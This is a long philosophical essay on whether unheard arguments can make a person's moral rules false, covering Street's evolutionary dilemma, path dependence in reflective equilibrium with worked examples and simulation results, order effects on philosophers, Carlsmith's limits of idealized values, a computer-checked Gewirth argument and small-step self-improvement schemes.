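Street describes the details as speculative and the influence of natural selection as indirect. Selection shaped basic tendencies that humans share with other animals, and those tendencies shaped the judgements people make when they reflect. The dilemma is about how this process relates to the independent truths that realists believe in.

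The first possibility is that there is no relation. Our moral judgements might then be true, but only by luck. A realist could reply that people also reflect, and that reflection can correct their judgements. Street agrees that reflection has changed people's values a great deal. But people can only test a moral judgement against their other moral judgements, which came from the same source. She compares this to sorting contaminated materials with contaminated tools.

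Unreliable starting judgements are a serious problem for the idea that unfound arguments are undiscovered evidence. Imagine someone with ten moral judgements who, whenever two conflict, drops the one that fits worse with the rest. If seven are true and fit together, arguments will tend to remove the three false ones. But if seven are false and fit together, the same procedure will remove the three true ones, and finding more arguments would only speed this up. Realists therefore need people's starting judgements to be fairly reliable.

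Realists could instead say that natural selection made our moral judgements reliable. Parfit suggested that humans may have evolved to respond to reasons, much as cheetahs evolved to run fast. On this account, people who could recognise moral truths had more surviving children. Street thinks there is a simpler and clearer explanation. The judgement that you should help those who help you prompts useful behaviour whether or not it is true, in the way that a reflex protects you by pulling your hand away from a hot surface.

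Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to accounts like Parfit's all fail. Other realists try to do without such an account. According to *Reason monolithism* (2023), the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon's realism succeeds in doing so and escapes Street's dilemma as she stated it, but faces another form of that dilemma.

I think the realist's best reply starts from the moral judgement that survival is usually good. If that is true, natural selection led people towards a truth when it led them to value survival, even though the truth played no part in the process. People would then have some accurate judgements to begin with, and arguments could help them correct the rest.

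One objection is that this assumes one of the judgements under suspicion. Chappell answers a similar complaint in the comments on *On Parfit on Knowing What Matters* (2018). He thinks it is excessively sceptical to demand a defence of all our beliefs about values that doesn't rely on any of them. We can test a few of these beliefs at a time against the others, but we can't doubt the whole system at once. It may also be enough that the system does reflect the truth. The same is arguably true of eyesight, since nobody can show that their senses are reliable without using them.

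This reply gives realists a reason not to abandon their moral beliefs, but Caligula could make it too. He could test his beliefs a few at a time, find that they all fit, and say that his system is the one that reflects the truth. The realist will answer that it doesn't. If realism is true, that answer is correct, but it wouldn't help anyone trying to find out whether they were in Caligula's position.

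Replying to Parfit, Street also says that she too believes there are truths about what matters and that people have some idea of what they are. She questions only whether these truths are independent of our attitudes. So people can reject realism and still believe that cruelty is bad. Subjectivists also don't have to explain a lucky match between evolved beliefs and independent truths. Enoch considers the need to explain such a match the most serious problem for his realism. He thinks realists can solve it, partly because it seems to arise for everything people know without observation, not only for ethics.

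### Subjectivism as a stopgap

Commenting on Carlsmith's essay about idealised values, Wei Dai asked whether idealising subjectivism might be an "interim meta-ethics" to use until people understand what morality really is. This would let people put off choosing between these views. When people were much more confused about mathematics and science, it might have been reasonable to work with the theory that the truths of those subjects are whatever an idealised version of you would believe, though few people would say that today.

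Carlsmith replied that he used to think that if there are independent moral truths and reflection leads to them, following your idealised values will get you there. On this view, if reflection might miss those truths, it is still your best chance of finding them, and if subjectivism is correct, you have lost nothing by reflecting.

He has since become less comfortable with this. He finds that questions about the nature of morality affect ordinary moral questions in many places, so staying neutral is harder than it looks. He also doubts that "just do your idealization procedure" describes anything definite, since someone has to choose the procedure. A stopgap that left that choice open wouldn't tell Bob which arguments to hear or in what order.

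Carlsmith also rejects Enoch's kind of realism, partly because he thinks its defenders have basically no answer to why our moral beliefs would match independent moral truths. Dai gives this less weight, because there may be an answer that humans aren't clever enough to have found yet. Dai's caution is fair, but it applies equally to the unsolved problems of subjectivism, so it supports staying undecided more than it supports realism.

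## The view that no full hearing of arguments fixes what a person values

Chappell raised the problem of order in 2008, in the comments on the post that followed Yudkowsky's account of Bob and Sally. He asked what would make it true that Bob was miscalculating his own morality rather than having a different one from Sally's. Another reader suggested a test. If Bob has miscalculated, you can show him the mistake and he will then get the right answer. If his full calculation differs from Sally's, no argument will bring them to agree, and they will become enemies.

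Chappell replied that this fails if there is more than one way to correct Bob. Suppose several series of arguments would each change his mind in a different direction, and he would then stick to his new conclusion whatever else he heard. Bob passes the test for every one of these conclusions, so the test can't identify which of them his morality really implies. Chappell thought that on Yudkowsky's theory nothing else could either. He suspected that such cases are very common, and that for any of us there may be "some schedule of information" that would lead us to radically different moral judgements. In that case there are probably no facts about what anybody's morality is. When the end result depends on the order in which a person meets the arguments, this is usually called path dependence.

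He also worried about stubborn people. Suppose Bob holds inconsistent moral beliefs and no argument can change his mind any more. If being wrong means that some argument would correct you, then Bob is no longer wrong, and his contradictions are part of his true morality.

Yudkowsky could answer that the idealised Bob wouldn't be stubborn, because he has better self-understanding and self-control. But no argument would persuade Bob to approve of torture for fun either, and most people would say that this is to his credit. Bob's reactions to arguments look the same whether he has a closed mind or a firm conviction, so someone has to judge which it is.

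Kauppinen and Hirvelä point out that path dependence is a much smaller problem for moral realists, who expect any method of inquiry to fail sometimes. A realist can say that a particular order of arguments misled Bob, but an idealising subjectivist can't.

### Two arguments in two orders

Suppose Bob has three moral commitments, which he holds with different strengths.

- P (strength 2): people with money to spare ought to give some of it to save distant strangers.
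- Q (strength 3): nobody ever has a duty to give up their own property for someone else.
- R (strength 4): anyone who can save a drowning child by ruining an expensive suit must do so.

Like Carlsmith's Giovanni, Bob thinks about P, Q and R on separate occasions and hasn't noticed any conflict. One argument shows that P and Q can't both be true, because money is property, and another shows that Q and R can't both be true, because a suit is property. P and R are compatible. Whenever an argument shows Bob that two of his commitments conflict, he drops the weaker one.

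If Bob hears the argument about money first, he drops P, because Q is stronger. Then he hears the argument about the suit and drops Q, because R is stronger still. That leaves only R. If he hears the argument about the suit first, he drops Q, so the argument about money has no effect on him and he keeps both P and R. The order of the two arguments therefore determines whether he thinks people should help distant strangers.

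This difference is easy to remove. In the first order, Bob gave up P only because it conflicted with Q, and he later gave up Q as well. If he rechecks whether each commitment he dropped still conflicts with a stronger one, he will take back P but not Q, and both orders will end with P and R. Anyone who reflected fully would presumably do this, so Chappell needs a different sort of case.

Suppose instead that Bob grows more attached to a commitment each time it wins a conflict, so that its strength rises by 2. If he hears the argument about money first, Q beats P and rises from 3 to 5. Q is now stronger than R, so the argument about the suit makes him drop R, and Q rises to 7. He concludes that he may let the child drown. If he hears the argument about the suit first, R beats Q and rises to 6, and he ends with P and R as before.

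| First argument | Winners gain nothing | Winners gain nothing, Bob reopens | Winners gain 2 | Winners gain 2, Bob reopens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money (P against Q) | R | P and R | Q | Q |
| Suit (Q against R) | P and R | P and R | P and R | P and R |

Reopening dropped commitments no longer helps. After the first order, P has a strength of 2 and R has 4, so each loses to Q at 7, and so would their combined strength of 6. After the second order, Q at 3 still loses to R at 6. In both cases Bob has heard both arguments, reconsidered everything he dropped, and removed every conflict, yet the two versions of Bob share none of these commitments.

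Any gain greater than 1 would have the same effect, since it lifts Q above R after Q's first win. Bob could make the two orders lead to the same result again by resetting every commitment to its original strength before he reopens them, but it isn't obvious that he should. The increase in Q's strength is a mistake if it happened only because Bob enjoyed winning an argument with Q. But if Q grew stronger because he saw how many of his other judgements it explained, resetting would discard something he had learned. He can't tell from either argument which increases to keep.

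Bob gives up Q if he hears the argument about the suit first, but R if he hears it second. So to say that Bob's rule is false because of an argument he hasn't heard, we also need to know what else he will have heard by then.

Bob might also never settle, for example if whatever he had read last always swayed him most.

### Simulating reflective equilibrium

We can't learn how common path dependence is from an invented example with three commitments. Some philosophers have approached the question by programming computers to seek reflective equilibrium. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) built a model in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, partly to answer critics who doubted that the idea could be made precise.

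The model represents a topic as a fixed list of sentences and their negations, plus a fixed set of valid arguments that connect them. A person's commitments are the sentences they accept. These may conflict, but they never include both a sentence and its negation. A theory is a consistent set of principles from the same list. The program scores each combination of commitments and theory on three measures.

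- Account is how closely the commitments match what follows from the theory.
- Systematicity is how much follows from how few principles.
- Faithfulness is how well the commitments preserve the ones the person started with.

The overall score is αA × account + αS × systematicity + αF × faithfulness, where the three weights add up to 1. The program finds the theory that scores best with the person's current commitments, then finds the commitments that score best with that theory. It repeats both steps until nothing changes. The result is a full equilibrium if no other combination scores higher and the commitments are exactly what follows from the theory.

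Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, illustrates this with a runaway trolley that is about to kill five people. A person starts with three judgements: a bystander may divert the trolley so that it kills one person instead, a bystander may not push a man off a bridge to stop it, and a judge may not have an innocent person executed to stop rioters from killing five hostages. The list also contains the principle that you must let five people die if saving them requires killing one. This principle implies the judgements about the bridge and the judge but contradicts the one about diverting the trolley. With weights of 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10, the program ends with the principle and the judgement that diverting the trolley is wrong.

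Beisbart and colleagues tried four starting points on a list of seven sentences, two of which acted as rival principles. Three led to the same principle and commitments, even though one of them had included the rival principle and was inconsistent. The fourth was evenly balanced between the two principles and could end with either, depending on a random choice. Those two end states agree about one of the seven sentences and contradict each other about four.

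They also ran the program from 500 random starting points, and 95 per cent of the runs ended with the highest possible score. The highest possible score depends on where the person started, so the process usually finds one of the best results for that person, but the figure doesn't measure whether different people would agree.

Freivogel tested agreement directly by generating 13,000 random sets of arguments, each about seven sentences, and giving each set two random starting points. About half of the 26,000 starting points led to at least one full equilibrium, and the results below exclude the rest.

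| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| How many starting points led to exactly one full equilibrium? | 10,440 of 13,621 (77%) |
| If both members of a pair had exactly one, how often was it the same? | 648 of 2,444 (27%) |
| How often could someone accept both sets of initial commitments without contradiction? | 7% |
| How often could someone accept both sets of final commitments without contradiction? | 31% |

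The 77 per cent figure matters most for Chappell's objection because it concerns one person with one starting point. In the other 23 per cent of cases, the same starting point led to two or more full equilibria. The order of the arguments can't explain this, because the program has all of them from the beginning and compares every possible theory or set of commitments at each step. The differences came only from ties, which the program broke at random. So even if Bob could take in every argument at once, his beliefs might still be able to settle in more than one place.

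Freivogel also examined the charge that reflective equilibrium can justify anything. For 30 of the random sets of arguments, he tried all 2,186 possible starting points. In a typical set, about 870 of them led to a full equilibrium, and these led to only about 22 different equilibria. Reflection therefore ruled out a great deal. But in all 30 sets, each sentence was part of some equilibria and its negation was part of others. Freivogel concludes that reflective equilibrium can justify several different views but not just any view.

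The share of pairs that ended in the same place also depended on the weights. Across the five settings Freivogel tried, it ranged from 15 per cent, where systematicity had a weight of 0.10, to 34 per cent, where it had a weight of 0.55. Someone who cares a lot about simple theories is more likely to agree with others who do. Beisbart and colleagues leave open whether the weights should be part of the method, vary with the topic, or be up to the person. If they are up to Bob, he partly chooses what he will end up believing.

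Kauppinen and Hirvelä make a similar point without a model. Many versions of reflective equilibrium don't specify how to adjust beliefs that conflict, so two people can start with the same beliefs and end up disagreeing. A rule against adjustments made only to save a favourite view doesn't solve this, because people can also disagree about which adjustments it forbids.

Real topics involve many more than seven sentences. One reconstruction of a paper by Thomson on the trolley problem uses 25, and the program can't compare all of the roughly 850 billion possible sets of commitments at every step. A later report covers four versions of the model, including two that change only one sentence at a time, which is closer to what a person could do. These two found a best state less often as the list grew from 12 sentences to 18. They may also miss sensible changes that depend on arguments with more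 than one premise. The report suggests letting such programs backtrack out of dead ends, much as Bob did when he reopened P.

Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, found far less agreement with a different kind of model. Their simulated people work through 32 possible cases one at a time, as philosophers do with thought experiments. Each case has five yes-or-no features. A person's rule consists of a typical case and a tolerance, which is how much another case can differ from the typical one and still fall under the rule. Some cases come with an intuition. When an intuition contradicts the rule, the person can change the typical case, change the tolerance, ignore the intuition, or postpone the case.

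Baumgaertner and Lassiter simulated people in groups of ten. All ten always reached an equilibrium, but unless they had a lot in common, they reached close to ten different ones. Starting with the same rule helped them agree. Having more intuitions reduced agreement, because each clash between an intuition and the rule was another chance to diverge. The simulated people converged well only if they shared a starting rule, a way of handling conflicts, a ranking of which features matter most, the number of intuitions and the order of the cases. Baumgaertner and Lassiter think it very unlikely that real people share all of this. They suspect that real people who do agree do so partly because they talk to each other, which the simulated people can't do.

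Some of this disagreement comes from the simulation's design. The simulated people never reopen a case once they have judged it, and Baumgaertner and Lassiter adopted this rule so that everyone would reach an equilibrium. As Bob's first example showed, refusing to reopen old decisions can be enough to create a difference. Baumgaertner and Lassiter also count two people as disagreeing if they differ on even one of the 32 cases.

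Simulations of this kind can't estimate how often real people would diverge, because random arguments about seven sentences aren't much like anyone's morality. Beisbart and colleagues' model also doesn't assign strengths to commitments, so it can't reproduce the way Bob became attached to Q. But the simulations undermine the hope that careful reasoning alone would bring everyone, or even one person, to a single result.

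### Philosophers and the order of cases

Experiments show that the order in which people consider cases affects their moral judgements, at least in the short run. In his blog post *instability of philosophers judgments* (2011), the American philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel explained that researchers had already found this effect in non-philosophers judging hypothetical cases. Philosophers disagreed about whether their own judgements were any better grounded. To find out, Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman presented moral scenarios in varying orders to professional philosophers, other academics and people outside academia.

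Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, reported that the order in which people saw moral scenarios affected their judgments, and that the effect was about as large for professional philosophers as for two comparison groups. The scenarios concerned whether it is worse to harm someone as a means than as a side effect, whether it is worse to do harm than to allow it, and whether luck affects how much blame a person deserves. The order also substantially influenced which general principles about these matters the philosophers endorsed.

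*Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) tested whether time to think would improve philosophers' judgments. Some participants had to wait and were encouraged to consider variants of the scenario or other ways of describing it, but the delay didn't reduce the effects. Philosophers were also no less susceptible than other academics. According to *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, the effects remain after allowing for philosophers' familiarity with the cases and self-rated expertise, and later research has confirmed them.

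*Order effects in moral judgment* (2012) argues that, in earlier research, the order of cases changed people's judgements only of actions they would normally accept, and only when they had just judged another action unacceptable. For example, someone who has just condemned pushing a man off the bridge may then condemn diverting the trolley, but approving of diverting the trolley first wouldn't make them approve of pushing the man.

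An answer that shifts during an experiment is very different from a settled difference in values. A philosopher who learned that the order of the cases had influenced them might also try to correct for it, as Bob would for his upbringing. But if they accepted a principle after one order and rejected it after the other, they would have to decide which answer to correct. Condemning the push first might have made them unfairly suspicious of diverting the trolley, or it might have helped them notice that both acts kill someone. They could know that the order changed their answer and still not know which of these had happened.

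### Carlsmith's three problems

An idealising subjectivist could try to avoid path dependence by specifying the procedure so fully that it has only one result. But *On the limits of idealized values* argues that every way of choosing the procedure has problems, which Carlsmith describes as indeterminacy, circularity and passivity.

The indeterminacy arises because people's values aren't stored separately from the rest of their thinking. If a robot had "maximise paperclips" stored in one part of its program, you could make it much cleverer without changing that part. Carlsmith thinks human beliefs, desires and habits of thought are a jumble, which the procedure is supposed to turn into definite values. You can't tell the procedure to keep the person's values fixed, because it is meant to produce them.

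Giving people full information may not be a neutral choice, because anyone who had it would be very strange. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines. This being can't explain the appeal in terms the present Carlsmith would understand, but insists that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a dreadful mistake. He may have discovered something precious or lost touch with everything Carlsmith cares about.

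Fully informed versions of the same person could also want different things. In ordinary life, you might meet someone who loves the Stoics, move to Delaware with her, read Seneca, make libertarian friends, and end up with values you would never otherwise have had. Perhaps a fully informed person's values would depend on similar accidents. Many subjectivists also believe that facts can't determine what you should want for its own sake. If they are right, knowing all the facts won't resolve a conflict between two things you already want for their own sake.

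Letting the person choose the procedure is circular. Bob may be as undecided about procedures as he is about abortion, and asking him to settle this by the best procedure is like asking people who can't agree on a voting system to vote on it using the best system. Even if he has a clear favourite, he could be wrong to favour it. He might learn that it would take away something he cherishes, and reasonably conclude that the procedure is flawed.

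If we ask instead which procedure Bob would choose once idealised, we first need to know how to idealise him. The idealised Bob's approval of the procedure that produced him isn't enough to justify it. Someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips might approve of the brainwashing because it led them to spend their life making paperclips. There is also no obvious point at which to stop idealising. If Bob's values are whatever ten copies of him would agree on after a thousand years of thought, it is unclear why they aren't whatever a hundred copies would agree on after a billion years.

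Carlsmith's third problem, passivity, is that someone who only tries to follow their ideal self may be unable to make up their mind. Suppose that what is good is whatever you would believe to be good if you had full information, and that you now have that information. You wonder whether pleasure is good. According to the theory, that depends on whether you believe it is, but you were waiting for the answer before forming a belief. Carlsmith notes that a version of the theory based on desires can avoid this problem, since people often find themselves wanting something without having decided to want it.

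He concludes that people must partly choose which of their hypothetical selves to listen to, and he thinks of these selves as advisers. One is a ghostly version of himself that can go anywhere in space and time and see directly what his actions do to other people. If it told him not to do something, he would be inclined to listen. He also imagines the ghost copying itself, improving itself and building a whole civilisation to work out what it values. He would trust its early reports a great deal, but trust later ones less and less as the ghosts became harder to understand. Eventually he would have to decide, rather than discover, whether they were still right about his values.

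A friend of Carlsmith's was upset to think that his ideal self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend could reject that self even if every procedure led to it. He compares his view to existentialism and admits that he hasn't fully worked it out.

If Bob may dismiss any future self who gives up his rule about abortion, it is hard to see how an argument he hasn't heard could make the rule false. Carlsmith still allows that people can be wrong about how to get what they already value, as Alfred is with his robot puppy. But Yudkowsky's claim was about false general rules, and most of those aren't mistakes of that kind.

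It is also unclear how Bob should choose. If he picks his advisers for agreeing with his present values, then those values determine the outcome and the advisers add little. If he doesn't, the choice looks arbitrary. Carlsmith recognises this difficulty and is moderately optimistic about solving it. He points out that a person making such a choice at least isn't indifferent between the options, as they would be between two identical things.

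### How much agreement is enough?

Carlsmith also considers two replies on behalf of idealising subjectivists, and together they greatly weaken Chappell's objection.

Partial agreement may be enough. Even if Carlsmith's possible selves disagree about a lot, hardly any of them would want to spend their lives eating bricks or torturing cats. So doing either would be a mistake for him, whichever of those selves he should listen to. In the same way, people who can't agree on a voting system can still agree to reject one under which everybody loses horribly.

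We can turn this into a rule. A moral belief of Bob's is true for him if he would keep it after every acceptable order of arguments, and false if he would give it up after every acceptable order. Otherwise there is no fact about it. When winning a conflict didn't make a commitment stronger, Bob dropped Q and kept R in both orders, so Q was false for him and R was true. When winning did make it stronger, what happened to all three commitments depended on the order, so under the rule there was no fact about any of them. How much the rule can settle for real people depends on how much the conclusions each person could reach after different orders overlap, which nobody has measured.

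Asking what a person would conclude in every order of hearing the arguments is more useful for showing that a belief is false than for finding the true one. Suppose Cindy would still be appalled by the creation of ten tormented people whatever order she heard the arguments in. She can't keep that judgement along with her rule that higher average welfare is always better, so the rule is false for her. In one order she might replace it with a rule about total welfare, and in another with a rule that compares only populations of the same size. Her original rule would be false even if there were no fact about which replacement is right. Yudkowsky's claim that unfound arguments can leave people with false rules therefore doesn't require a single right replacement.

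The other reply is that some indeterminacy is normal. Nobody can say exactly how much hair a man must lose to be bald, but some men clearly are. One of the readers who answered Chappell in 2008 argued similarly that the physical facts never completely determine which computation a physical system is performing, but that we can work with an imperfect model of it, just as engineers use imperfect models of the world to build bridges that stay up.

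Baldness is a less troubling case than Bob's, however. People are unsure whether an almost bald man counts as bald, and the answer rarely matters. But one version of Bob is sure that he must save the drowning child, and the other is sure that he needn't. This kind of indeterminacy does no harm while Bob is only thinking about the question, or if either answer would be acceptable, but it matters a great deal if he is standing beside the pond and has to decide what to do.

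A commenter on Carlsmith's essay suggested dealing with indeterminacy in "little baby steps". You make a small improvement that you already trust, such as removing an urgent danger that leaves you no time to think, and let the improved version of you choose the next one. Carlsmith agreed that this was a reasonable practical guide. The commenter warned that even simple steps involve value judgements and can change the balance between a person's conflicting desires. Bob's second example shows how this could go wrong. He took only two steps, each time giving up the belief he held less strongly, and ended up willing to let the child drown.

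## Telling a legitimate argument from one that merely changes a mind

A few months in a cult or a blow to the head might have made Bob as willing to let the child drown as the two arguments did. Any view that bases Bob's values on what he would think after some improvement has to separate arguments from such influences. The things that could change his mind include brainwashing, which could lead him to value almost anything. Yudkowsky excluded arguments that hack the brain, but he said little about how to distinguish them from legitimate ones beyond appealing to the person's own standards.

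Realists have an easier task, at least in principle, because they can call a method of persuasion bad if it tends to lead people away from the moral truth. *On the limits of idealized values* gives the example of an orator who convinces you that two plus two is five. The orator has led you astray because the sum has a right answer and you no longer believe it. An idealising subjectivist has no such independent answer to check basic values against.

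### Three meanings of "valid"

When people call an argument "valid", they may mean that its conclusion follows from its premises, that its premises are true or at least accepted, or that the listener ought to be moved by it. An argument can have one of these properties and lack another.

Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, had excellent reasons to believe in the ether, a medium that supposedly carried light. Ballantyne (2013), in *Knockdown Arguments*, thinks it plausible that they even had a knockdown argument for it, which is roughly an argument that you would be strongly irrational to reject if you understood it and had no reason to doubt that you did. If they did, they ought to have been persuaded by it, even though the ether does not exist.

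Ballantyne also describes Claire, who understands a knockdown argument perfectly but has good reason to believe, wrongly, that she has just eaten peyote. She knows that peyote clouds people's thinking, so she suspects that she has misunderstood the argument, and it isn't irrational for her to hold off on accepting it. Whether an argument ought to persuade people therefore depends partly on what else they have reason to believe.

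An argument can be knockdown even if some experts have never heard it, so an unfound moral argument could be knockdown too. The philosophers David Lewis and Peter van Inwagen thought philosophy had hardly any knockdown arguments, but another philosopher, Alan Gewirth, thought he had found one for the supreme principle of morality.

### Gewirth's argument, checked by computer

Gewirth tried to derive moral rights from the bare fact that someone acts for a purpose. In outline, the argument runs as follows.

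1. I act for some purpose that I have freely chosen.
2. I regard that purpose as good.
3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose at all.
4. So my freedom and well-being are necessary goods for me.
5. So I have a right to them, which means that other people ought not to interfere with them.
6. Every other agent can reason in the same way, so every agent has this right.

If this argument works, it is the kind that Korsgaard thinks the coherent Caligula must have missed. Caligula acts for purposes, so he would have to grant his victims a right to their freedom and well-being or contradict himself.

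Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, translated Gewirth's argument into formal logic and checked it with Isabelle, a program that verifies proofs. They found that it needed small repairs, so they added premises about goodness and interference that Gewirth had left unstated. They also changed Kant's principle that "ought" implies "can", so that if something ought to be the case, it also *ought* to be possible. With these repairs, an ordinary laptop can verify the whole proof in under a second.

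Fuenmayor and Benzmüller say that they aren't defending Gewirth's theory. They have shown that the conclusion of the repaired argument follows, which is the first of the three properties. A critic who rejects that conclusion now has to reject a definition, the underlying logic, or at least one of the nine axioms, several of which are open to doubt.

- *If something is necessarily good for me, and possible, then it ought to be the case.* This is one of the added premises, and probably the weakest. An egoist could agree that he ought to protect his own freedom, in the sense that it would be prudent. But a right requires an "ought" that binds other people, and the formal theory builds both from a single notion of obligation. The egoist can say that he will fight for his freedom although nobody has a duty to leave him alone.
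- *Somebody interferes with my well-being if and only if I can't have it.* This is also an addition. It implies that if an incurable disease makes my well-being impossible, somebody must be interfering with it. A critic could accept only that interference makes well-being impossible, and then someone would have to check whether the proof still works.
- *Everyone needs freedom and well-being for every purpose.* A hunger striker seems to be a counterexample, since they pursue their purpose by giving up their well-being.
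- *Whoever acts for a purpose regards it as good.* Smokers who hate their habit may seem to be exceptions. Gewirth could answer that they value the cigarette at least enough to light it.

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller also used a program to confirm that the axioms don't contradict one another. The program found a situation with only one individual in which all the axioms are true. This proves that the axioms are consistent, but it doesn't show that they can all hold among several people who interfere with each other.

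Like the egoist, Caligula can reject one of the proof's axioms instead of granting his victims' rights. Cindy faced a similar choice, but she was sure of her judgement about the twenty tormented people, whereas Caligula can reject the first axiom on the list without giving up anything he cares about. To say that the proof ought to move him anyway, one would need a further argument for that axiom.

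### Would it have worked whatever its content?

One proposed test of persuasion is whether it would have worked for any conclusion. If an orator, or some strange pattern of pixels, could have convinced you of anything, then your new belief in egoism is no evidence for egoism.

Carlsmith finds two problems with this. First, some ordinary ways of acquiring values seem to fail the test. You love your family and your home town, but if you had grown up elsewhere you would have loved a different family and town. Second, some persuasion that looks like manipulation passes. Suppose a certain novel regularly turns its readers into egoists. It contains no falsehoods or logical errors, and its effect depends on its content. You think of yourself as an altruist, and you learn that it would convert you too. The novel may brainwash people, or it may give them a glimpse of a better way to live. You know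 that you would believe the second after reading it, but you can't infer from this that you would be right.

Thomson, too, changed people's minds with a story, and Brandt, Railton and Lewis all wanted the idealised person to imagine things vividly, which weakens the objection that a novel isn't an argument. In Carlsmith's example, Denny is about to buy a grand piano although he knows that the $10,000 could save several lives through a malaria charity. If he imagined those lives more vividly, he would want to give the money away. Many people will welcome Denny's change of heart but distrust one caused by the novel, though both may come from making one side of a choice more vivid.

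People can, however, check the violinist case's effect on them more easily than the novel's. Bob can say which rule the case threatens. He can also test his reaction by changing the details, such as being plugged in for nine minutes instead of nine months, or volunteering instead of being kidnapped. A reader of the novel who can report only that egoism now seems attractive has much less to test. The reader may still have learned something, but neither they nor anyone else can easily find out whether they have.

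### Does the person approve of it?

Another test is whether the influence meets the person's own standards. This works well for Bob, who discounts his Christian upbringing because he himself thinks it shouldn't count. It also works well for Carlsmith's Betty, who is passionate about a cause but would reject the feeling if she knew it came from wanting to impress her friend Beatrice.

It works less well for Harriet, who has a sadistic desire for her co-worker to suffer and wishes she didn't. By Harriet's own standards, the wish should override the desire. But the wish is only another of her desires, and Carlsmith asks why a desire about desires should have priority over the rest. Few people would mind the result in this case. But if Harriet instead felt compassion for her co-worker and wished she could be more ruthless, the same test would imply that she should get rid of her compassion.

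Some people also have standards that would serve them badly. Someone might want to settle their beliefs early and deceive themselves from then on, or might be happy to stare at the hypnotic pixels. One possible response is that they wouldn't want this if they were wiser, so we could ask what an improved version of them would approve of.

But the novel's readers approve of the novel, just as the brainwashed paperclip enthusiast approved of the brainwashing. So we need some other reason to defer to an improved self, and the obvious one is that it knows more.

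The galaxy-sized Carlsmith, who wants to fill the world with ricocheting light, knows far more than anyone alive. When the present Carlsmith asks what is appealing about this, the larger one says it is kind of like happiness and mentions abstract jazz. He thinks "no" is the closest short answer to whether it is conscious. Other people can check an ordinary unfound argument once somebody finds it, but the galaxy-sized Carlsmith has no argument that the present one could follow, so the present one would have to take his word. Patients take a doctor's word for things they don't understand, but they can see whether the doctor's other patients recover, and nobody has a comparable record for advice about basic values.

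Carlsmith also asks what an ant would value if it had full information. If you were deciding whether to put down your dog Fido, you probably wouldn't give much say to a being that used to be Fido but now has a galaxy-sized brain. Carlsmith admits that this objection isn't precise. Still, anyone who would give a similarly enhanced human the last word about a human life should be able to explain why humans are different from dogs.

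### Small steps

The AI researcher Paul Christiano suggested in a comment improving yourself in "baby steps", with each version of you approving the next. Bob judges only a slightly better-informed Bob, who judges the one after that, so the original Bob never has to judge a being he can't understand.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses a similar idea in a proposal for guiding a powerful AI. A person evaluates only what would happen to them over the next 24 hours and chooses someone to take over the decisions after that, by default their near-future self. The new decision-maker chooses another, and so on, until one of them understands enough to judge the distant future.

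Stuart Armstrong, who also works on AI safety, shows how a series of approved steps might go wrong. Armstrong 1 wants to be more altruistic. Armstrong 2 makes himself perfectly altruistic towards humans and starts to care more about animals. Armstrong 3 can't see why humans should come first, so he decides to care equally about all sentient creatures. Armstrong 4 finds sentience hard to define and extends his concern to everything alive. Armstrong 5 finds "alive" vague too, because of viruses, and decides to value whatever is worthwhile, including art and beauty. Armstrong 6 sees beauty in everything. Armstrong 7 is distressed that animals eat one another and destroy valuable rocks, and concludes that he should wipe out all life and preserve the objects that remain.

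Armstrong's readers disagreed about which step to forbid. One chose the first, because "more altruism" is too vague to be a safe goal. Another chose the last, because the earlier steps at least had reasons behind them. A third imagined asking an AI to block the bad step. The AI would need to know which step that was, so the person would ask it to make them a little smarter so they could tell, but the AI would then need to know which ways of making people smarter are safe.

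Some of the steps contain an identifiable mistake. For example, as another reader noted, the lack of a sharp line around sentience doesn't make all living things equally sentient. But such a mistake is easier to see once you know where it leads, and later steps may not correct it. Armstrong's *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* explains why. People stop reflecting when they no longer feel any urge to revise their morality, and by then they can judge the result only by that morality. Someone struggling to reconcile the preservation of human cultures with individual freedom could make the task much easier by dropping one of the two, and would then be unlikely to take it back.

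Armstrong's remedy is to let his original values prevail whenever the conflict is large. This would stop Armstrong 7, but one reader pointed out that if people could veto any future self they now object to, a committed racist would veto every self who had stopped being racist. The reader's compromise was to allow only two or three steps, which limits how far anyone can go wrong but also how far they can improve. Another suggestion was to have Armstrong 1 and Armstrong 7 debate the change and accept it only if Armstrong 1 was persuaded, but someone asked whether he could be persuaded under hypnosis.

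A commenter on Armstrong's schema proposed that reflection should never make a person's morality less complex. That rule might have saved the value that the struggling person dropped. But it would also forbid giving up separate moral rules for different races, which makes a person's morality both simpler and better.

Christiano expects the small-steps approach to lose its value quickly once people have dealt with the most urgent and obvious problems. After that, they still have to decide which kinds of improvement are best.

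### When you can't find the mistake

In practice, people have to respond to arguments without consulting any future selves. Suppose Bob hears an argument with twenty steps and thinks each step is 95 per cent likely to be sound, independently of the others. The chance that all twenty are sound is 0.95^20, or about 36 per cent, so Bob could find every step convincing and still think the argument probably contains a mistake. The same is true of any argument with fourteen or more such steps. To be 95 per cent confident in all twenty steps together, he would need to be about 99.7 per cent confident in each one.

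The steps may not be independent. If they all depend on the same idea, they could either all be sound or all be unsound, and the chance that all of them are sound could be as high as 95 per cent. The conclusion could also be true even if the argument is bad.

Bob's estimates must be consistent with his other beliefs. Suppose the argument concludes that he may let the child drown, and he starts out 99 per cent sure that he may not. If all twenty steps are sound, the conclusion is true. So he can't consistently think there is a 36 per cent chance that they are all sound but only a 1 per cent chance that the conclusion is true. He must become less confident in some of the steps, in his duty to the child, or in both. It can be reasonable for him to decide that some of the steps are weaker than they look, even if he can't say which.

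This reply is less convincing against a short argument. Cindy's argument has only one disputed premise, her own rule, and one piece of arithmetic. A computer can remove nearly all doubt about whether a long argument's conclusion follows from its premises, but not about whether the premises are true. Someone who gave each of the nine axioms in the Gewirth proof an independent 95 per cent chance of being true would put the chance that all nine are true at 63 per cent.

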